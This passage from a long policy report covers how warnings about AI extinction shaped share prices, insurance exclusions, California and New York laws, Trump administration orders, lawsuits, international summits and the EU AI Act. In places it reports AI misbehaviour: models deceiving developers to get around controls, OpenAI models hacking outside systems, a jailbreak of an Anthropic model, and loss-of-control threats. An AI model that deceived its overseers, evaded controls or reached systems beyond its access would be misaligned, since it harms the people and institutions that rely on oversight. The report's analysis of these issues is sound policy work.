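| Micron | about −5% | about −4.5 points | +6.7% | +6.1 points |
| Anthropic | not yet listed | – | +15.9% | +15.2 points |

The 15% rise in Anthropic's shares is not a reliable measure of how much the delay added to the company's value. Anthropic had been on the stock market only since 19 November, which left six days of earlier prices for comparison. Its shares had dropped below their offer price of $83 the week before, then rose 11% on Friday 27 November, before the essay came out, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) treats Monday's gains as part of a continuing recovery from a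 sell-off in AI shares.

There was also other news about Anthropic that day. According to the South Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), Reuters had reported that the company had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%. Investors may have bought Anthropic for the same reason, since it could sell an AI that finds such flaws. The South Korean report itself suggests that the delay increased trust in Anthropic and that some buyers were looking for a bargain.

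The rise in Anthropic's shares is less surprising than International Business Times' *Anthropic shares jump 15% after CEO calls for limits on advanced AI* (2026) suggests, because the delay under Amodei's proposal would probably cost the company little. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less. News about encryption or a recovering market could easily outweigh that. The cost could be higher if a rival permanently won customers during the six weeks, or lower because Anthropic expects to make up some of the lost time.

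A more cynical explanation is that investors expect the laws Amodei wants would protect Anthropic from competition. If so, its rivals' shares should have fallen, but those of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, rose 7.4%. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the general recovery could have hidden a small loss.

Over the next two days, ordinary business news moved chip shares at least as much as talk of a slowdown had. AMD rose 8.4% on 1 December after Waymo chose its processors for robotaxis, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). That was twice as much as it had fallen on 14 September. Nvidia gained 2.7% on 1 December, then lost more than 3% the next day because lawmakers were unconvinced by its chief executive's explanations in a controversy over his conduct, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation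 continues* (2026).

### Whether alarm attracts or repels capital

Anthropic's share offering is a better test of investors' reaction than one day's prices, because investors put in new money. In November, about two months after Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet within a year, the company raised $81 billion. It sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it first proposed, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026).

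The warning clearly did not stop Anthropic from raising money. Nature's argument would suggest that it helped, but that is harder to tell because investors had plenty of other reasons to want shares in a leading AI company. If warnings mainly made AI look more valuable, AI shares should also have risen on 14 September, but most fell. However, investors heard a warning together with a proposal to slow down that day, so we can't tell from the fall how they would respond to a warning alone.

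Investors may be more worried about regulation than they used to be. AP attributes November's sell-off in AI shares partly to the Democrats' victories in that month's midterm elections, which could lead to tougher restrictions. It also cites high interest rates and an older fear that AI will never earn enough to justify what companies have spent on it.

### Business customers

Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges worried some start-ups that buy AI. Start-ups that build products on another company's model have good reason to be nervous, because they often plan features that the current model can't yet handle well. A delay to the next model would then delay their product too.

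Other customers might welcome a delay. A start-up that competes with an AI company's own products would have more time before the next version could copy what the start-up does. And if Amodei is right that businesses use little of AI's existing value, most established companies have plenty to do with the models they already have. Even customers who worry about a delay won't necessarily switch to a rival.

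### What investors are told and what they can vote on

OpenAI told investors in its for-profit arm that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that its duty to its mission took precedence over making a profit. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic has had the same legal form since it was founded.

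This form gives directors a defence if shareholders complain that a safety delay cost them money. It doesn't oblige directors to delay anything. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's, so a member of the public who thinks either company is endangering everyone can't use this law.

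Large technology companies have warned investors about AI for years, in much narrower terms. Microsoft's 2018 annual report cautioned that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that controversial uses could damage its reputation. Annual reports have to describe risks to the investment, so harm to the rest of the world counts only if it hurts the company through lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. A company also protects itself from lawsuits by listing a risk, so the list is a poor guide to what its executives fear.

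Shareholders can put proposals about AI to a vote. In 2024 a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and publish its ethical guidelines won about 37% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43%. Both failed, but this was high support for proposals that management opposed. They came from a federation of trade unions and were more about workers than extinction. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold shares with extra votes, which give them a majority at each company. Mark Zuckerberg could refuse a slowdown even if every other Meta shareholder wanted one.

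### Insurers

Insurers have changed what they do more clearly than most investors have, by declining to cover some losses AI may cause. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

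Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, almost always between 70 and 130, and can set its prices to cover roughly $100 million. If instead all 10,000 businesses use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims, costing $10 billion, in the other year. The average is still $100 million a year, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

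Warnings of extinction have probably had little influence on these exclusions. Lawsuits over chatbots' mistakes give insurers a more immediate reason, and insurers don't need to set money aside for extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim. The exclusions may still affect how companies behave, because a business that has to pay for its own AI failures has more reason to test a system before relying on it and to ask the developer to share the liability. This incentive, like liability in general, is weakest for the worst disasters.

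## Warnings and lawmaking in the United States

Warnings about AI reached American lawmakers quickly, but the state laws that followed mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and they don't require anyone to withhold a model. In June 2026, without passing a law, the federal government forced two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks because officials feared foreign spies and hackers.

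### California's first attempt

The shortest path from a warning to a bill runs through California. Less than a year after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. (In California, a group that sponsors a bill has usually helped to write it.)

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. In the version that passed in August 2024, the developer of such a model would have had to:

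- write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control, all before training began
- test the model before putting it to use, and hold it back if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm"
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report dangers without punishment.

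The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight, the closest the bill came to addressing loss of control. If a violation did harm or created an imminent threat, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

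Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Leaders of OpenAI and Google had signed the statement on extinction, and this was the first major bill that would have made their companies act on it.

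OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with risks to national security, and that a state law would drive engineers and companies out of California. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose tool. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li feared that companies would stop releasing open-weight models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them, and that universities would suffer most. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this concern. Under them, developers had to take reasonable care but did not have to guarantee safety or be able to shut down copies that had left their control.

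Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

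### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on rules for frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside checks and whistleblower protections. It also found that the evidence for risks from weapons and loss of control had grown in the few months since their draft. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on the report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

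SB 53 imposes different duties but uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's complaint about singling out large models can't explain why he accepted it. The table also includes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and takes effect in 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
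| Main target | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
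| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York bill changed in a similar way within a year. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. So the governors of the two states most willing to regulate frontier AI accepted disclosure requirements but refused to ban risky releases.

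SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the attorney general can take a company to court over promises that only the company could enforce before. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards did not apply. The dispute shows the weakness of letting a company write the rule it has to obey. The company can also loosen the rule, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

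The fines are small, so bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

SB 53 comes closer to the experts' warnings than any other American measure. Its opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Companies must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. But the law sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and does not mention extinction. Hochul similarly presented the RAISE Act as a safety and transparency law for the biggest developers.

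### Attempts to override state laws

Many in the industry want Congress to replace these laws with a single national standard. Their case has some merit, because a company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for everyone, and a start-up can't afford lawyers to track fifty legislatures. But Congress has not passed a national standard. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting anything in their place. The Senate removed that clause by 99 votes to 1.

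President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. He gave competitiveness as the reason. In the same order he asked Congress to override state AI laws, except those meant to protect children. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force.

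In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise that Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. At about the same time, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, were circulating their own draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI's proposal would preserve the disclosure duties in the state laws even if Congress later overrode those laws. It would also fix those duties at a level two governors had already weakened, unless states could still go further, as Dario Amodei wants.

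### The June order on early access

Federal action in 2026 followed a company's warning about its own model rather than an open letter. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office and had resisted new rules since, but within two months of the announcement he signed an order on frontier models.

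A draft executive order would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). He signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

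The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered.
3. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
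4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

Heath (2026) points out in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the 30 days therefore run before the release to partners, not the release to the public. The whole arrangement is voluntary, and the order adds that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. An analysis in Lawfare describes that sentence as left over from a fight over "whether voluntary stays voluntary". OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order.

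The reasons it gives are cybersecurity, national security and American leadership in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. As a result, a model that was very good at deceiving its developers but poor at hacking would not be covered, even though people who warn about loss of control fear that kind of model most.

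### Two Anthropic models leave the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, because American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

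Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. It says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this was the only way to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not tell which users were foreign. The ban on foreign staff may also have slowed the company's internal research, which most safety rules do not affect.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without one, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly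 all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on a 2018 law that gave it power over emerging technologies, but export specialists told Reuters that the rules don't control remote access, which is how nearly all customers use an AI model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

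Anthropic and the government were also already in conflict. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. That makes the recall harder to understand, unless the officials hadn't known about the jailbreak. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that another administration might have done the same for good reasons, but argues that there is little reason to trust this one, given its history of punishing opponents.

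On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

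### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, and officials cited security concerns. OpenAI complied on 26 June, and Altman called it "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wide release, which OpenAI set for the next day.

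The request delayed the public release by only about two weeks, but it matters more as a precedent, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the June order had in practice created an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side politically, reached the same conclusion. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

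People who want governments to be able to block dangerous models might welcome this. Anthropic itself wants governments to have that power, but through a process set out in law by Congress, with clear standards and a basis in technical facts. Without published standards, a company can't know what to fix, and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political favour. The Center for American Progress notes that nothing would stop officials from holding back one company's model while approving a rival's. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) is more hopeful in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that Congress could build on the order's testing and early access, since a proper mandatory system would need both anyway.

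### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's public statements about AI changed a great deal in the autumn of 2026, but his policy changed much less. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That week the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

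On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (He had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title says nothing about how capable the systems are.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

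1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking into systems or getting access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

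The accord's clause on unintended access responds to the summer's hacking incidents. It is the closest any federal document in this period came to addressing loss of control, but the accord does not mention extinction.

The agreement also has no legal force. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

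State law could still make the accord partly enforceable. If a company writes the four layers into the safety framework that SB 53 makes it publish, California can fine it for not following them. Without enforcement of this kind, the accord depends on companies listening to their own safety teams. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

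On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

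Trump may have come to take the risk more seriously, or he may have been responding to voters' growing concern ahead of the November election. His statements fit either explanation. He did not support any binding rules for companies during those two months.

### The administration's case about China

The administration has a serious reason for resisting such rules. *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's plan for AI, opens with Trump's statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance is a national security imperative.

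An American law binds OpenAI but not DeepSeek. If advanced AI is as powerful as the people warning about it say, whoever builds it first could gain a decisive military and economic advantage. If the United States held back, that advantage would go to the Chinese government, which tells outsiders little about its AI programmes and doesn't answer to voters. China's best models are only some months behind, so even a modest delay uses up much of the American lead. If the lead is six months, a 90-day review that stopped progress would erase half of it, which makes Trump's objection to the May draft easier to understand.

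The lead is also useful for safety. A country that is ahead can find the security flaws in its own power grid and banks before an enemy has a model that can exploit them, and it has more time to work on safeguards. A country that has fallen behind can do neither and has little to offer in negotiations. Restrictions also carry a commercial risk. Sacks warned in June, in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that limiting access to the best American models meant departing from a winning strategy "at our peril". Sobhan reports that when Washington turned off Fable and Mythos, some European lawmakers called its power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. American companies may lose foreign customers who reach the same conclusion, perhaps to Chinese rivals.

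This argument is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against the measures lawmakers have considered. A company can train its next model while the current one is under review, so a 90-day review before release could delay progress by far less than 90 days. The review might also protect the US lead, since Chinese developers can't copy the outputs of a model that isn't on sale. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes some staff time and has little effect on the race.

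Amodei shares the fear of China but thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage (quoted in ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). That is plausible if the lead over China is large compared with the delay, and less so if the lead is a few months.

The disagreement also depends on whether the winner would control the system it built. The administration's argument assumes it would. If developers can't control a sufficiently advanced system, building one before China does is no advantage to the United States, and the race would end in an accident. People who think misuse is the main danger will therefore find the case for racing much more convincing than people who worry about loss of control.

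### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence who would write the rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a national standard in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

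These early figures leave out the last months of the campaign, but they show how unequal the two sides were at the start. Brockman signed the White House accord and later joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence, but he also helped fund a campaign against the lawmaker behind one of the few binding laws on frontier AI.

### What the November elections show

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), calls AI a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Extinction was not a main theme, as one would expect when so few voters rank AI as a top issue.

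The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

These results don't show that voters rewarded candidates for supporting AI safety. In a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, a group that had backed more Republicans would have done badly whatever its position on AI. Campaign groups also choose whom to support, and one that backs likely winners will have a good record even if it changes no votes. The advertisements often did not discuss AI. Leading the Future, for example, attacked Bores over his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities, so the voters it persuaded were not necessarily voting on AI. To measure the effect of the issue,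 researchers would have to compare similar districts where candidates talked about AI to different degrees, or test randomly assigned messages on voters.

Politicians may not wait for that research. If members of Congress believe that $125 million bought the industry very little, they will fear the industry less, whatever actually moved voters. According to Transformer, strong legislation has become much more likely for reasons like these, but it would still need Trump's signature. Without that, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses. By the summer, members had already introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress regards as early attempts at a proper framework. A Democratic Congress also makes it harder to override state laws without replacing them with something strong.

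### Executives' warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. No state or federal official had based a measure so directly on that danger.

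Suing under California's unfair competition law makes some sense, because it lets a judge order a company to stop a practice without a new statute or proof that the company meant harm. The executives' statements also help, because courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own words against it, and a warning that AI could kill everyone is more damaging from a chief executive than from a critic.

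Winning will still be difficult. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and an extinction that may never happen has not yet caused anyone such a loss. The nonprofits may get around this, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight a practice as a loss. They would then have to persuade a judge that building frontier models is unfair even though the legislature has passed SB 53, which regulates the activity without forbidding it. The companies will also point out that their leaders' warnings usually came with an argument that careful companies should build AI. A judge might well decide that elected lawmakers should be the ones to halt an industry.

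The suit could discourage the warnings it relies on. If a chief executive's warnings can be used as evidence for shutting the company down, its lawyers have strong reason to recommend silence. Companies that sell shares are less free to stay silent, since they must tell investors about serious risks. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

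## International summits, agreements and European law

Within two years, the warnings of 2023 had helped to produce a series of summits, several government testing institutes and an international scientific report. None of these can force a company to do anything, but since August 2026 the European Union has had the power to fine developers of the most capable models and to order a model off the European market.

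### From the extinction statement to Bletchley Park

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the statement and said that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet, and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had quoted the same statement to the European Parliament in September.

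These speeches are unusually good evidence of influence, because both leaders cited the warning while explaining a policy. But in April Sunak's government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, and he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement. He also wanted Britain to become a centre of the industry. The statement probably strengthened a plan already taking shape.

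The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the United States announced an institute of its own, and several other countries followed. The institutes' staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network or helping a novice make a pathogen. The leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary, so Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the British institute first.

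The governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Experts nominated by about 30 countries advise on it, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It summarises the evidence and deliberately recommends no policies. The 2026 edition concludes that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, which suggests that the report isn't alarmist, even though Bengio had signed both of the main 2023 warnings.

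### From safety to growth

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves. One of the 16 was the Chinese developer now called Z.AI.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was mainly about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At least in Britain, the work changed less than the name, and the institute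 kept testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

India's summit in February 2026 went further in the same direction. Its organisers emphasised development and access for poorer countries, and the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced around $100 billion of investment. The United States and China both endorsed the voluntary closing declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

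Catastrophic risk returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026, at meetings outside this series. On 16 September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said governments could not ignore the concerns of people building the technology, but that isolated, unverifiable pauses by companies would not solve the problem. A week later Bengio, Altman and Amodei briefed a Security Council meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

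Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that month's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. Few people had used a chatbot capable enough to cause concern in 2017, so the increase is weak evidence for the effect of any particular warning.

### What European law requires

The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, barely covered general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for them after ChatGPT came out, although France, Germany and Italy argued as late as November 2023 that the developers should regulate themselves. ChatGPT's success probably did more than the warnings to get these rules into the Act. The warnings did have some influence, since the preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves or train other models.

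The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk". This means, roughly, a risk particular to the most capable models that could seriously harm public health, safety, basic rights or society as a whole, and that could spread through the many products built on them. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common rule of thumb is

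operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's learned numbers and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With twice as many parameters, it would be well over.

The developer of such a model must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold
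- test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that sign it must give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model before release and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must find another way to show that it complies.

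The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

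In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. That November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to those dates in May 2026. The Commission had already abandoned a draft law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

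The systemic-risk duties kept their original dates, so the EU postponed protection against some of AI's everyday harms but not its rules on catastrophe. Critics of extinction warnings feared this sort of outcome, but the warnings don't explain it well. Businesses had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed to comply with the high-risk rules weren't ready.

A more serious weakness is that the Act regulates companies through the European market, so most of its duties may never apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Yet several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved were released.

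### China's position and the incident hotline

China already requires approval before release, but mostly to screen for political content. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Official guidance published in 2024 and 2025 also discusses loss of control over AI, but it isn't binding.

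China wants governments to regulate AI together, preferably through the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It also has a commercial motive, since the United States restricts its access to advanced chips and it combines these proposals with demands for wider access to technology. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

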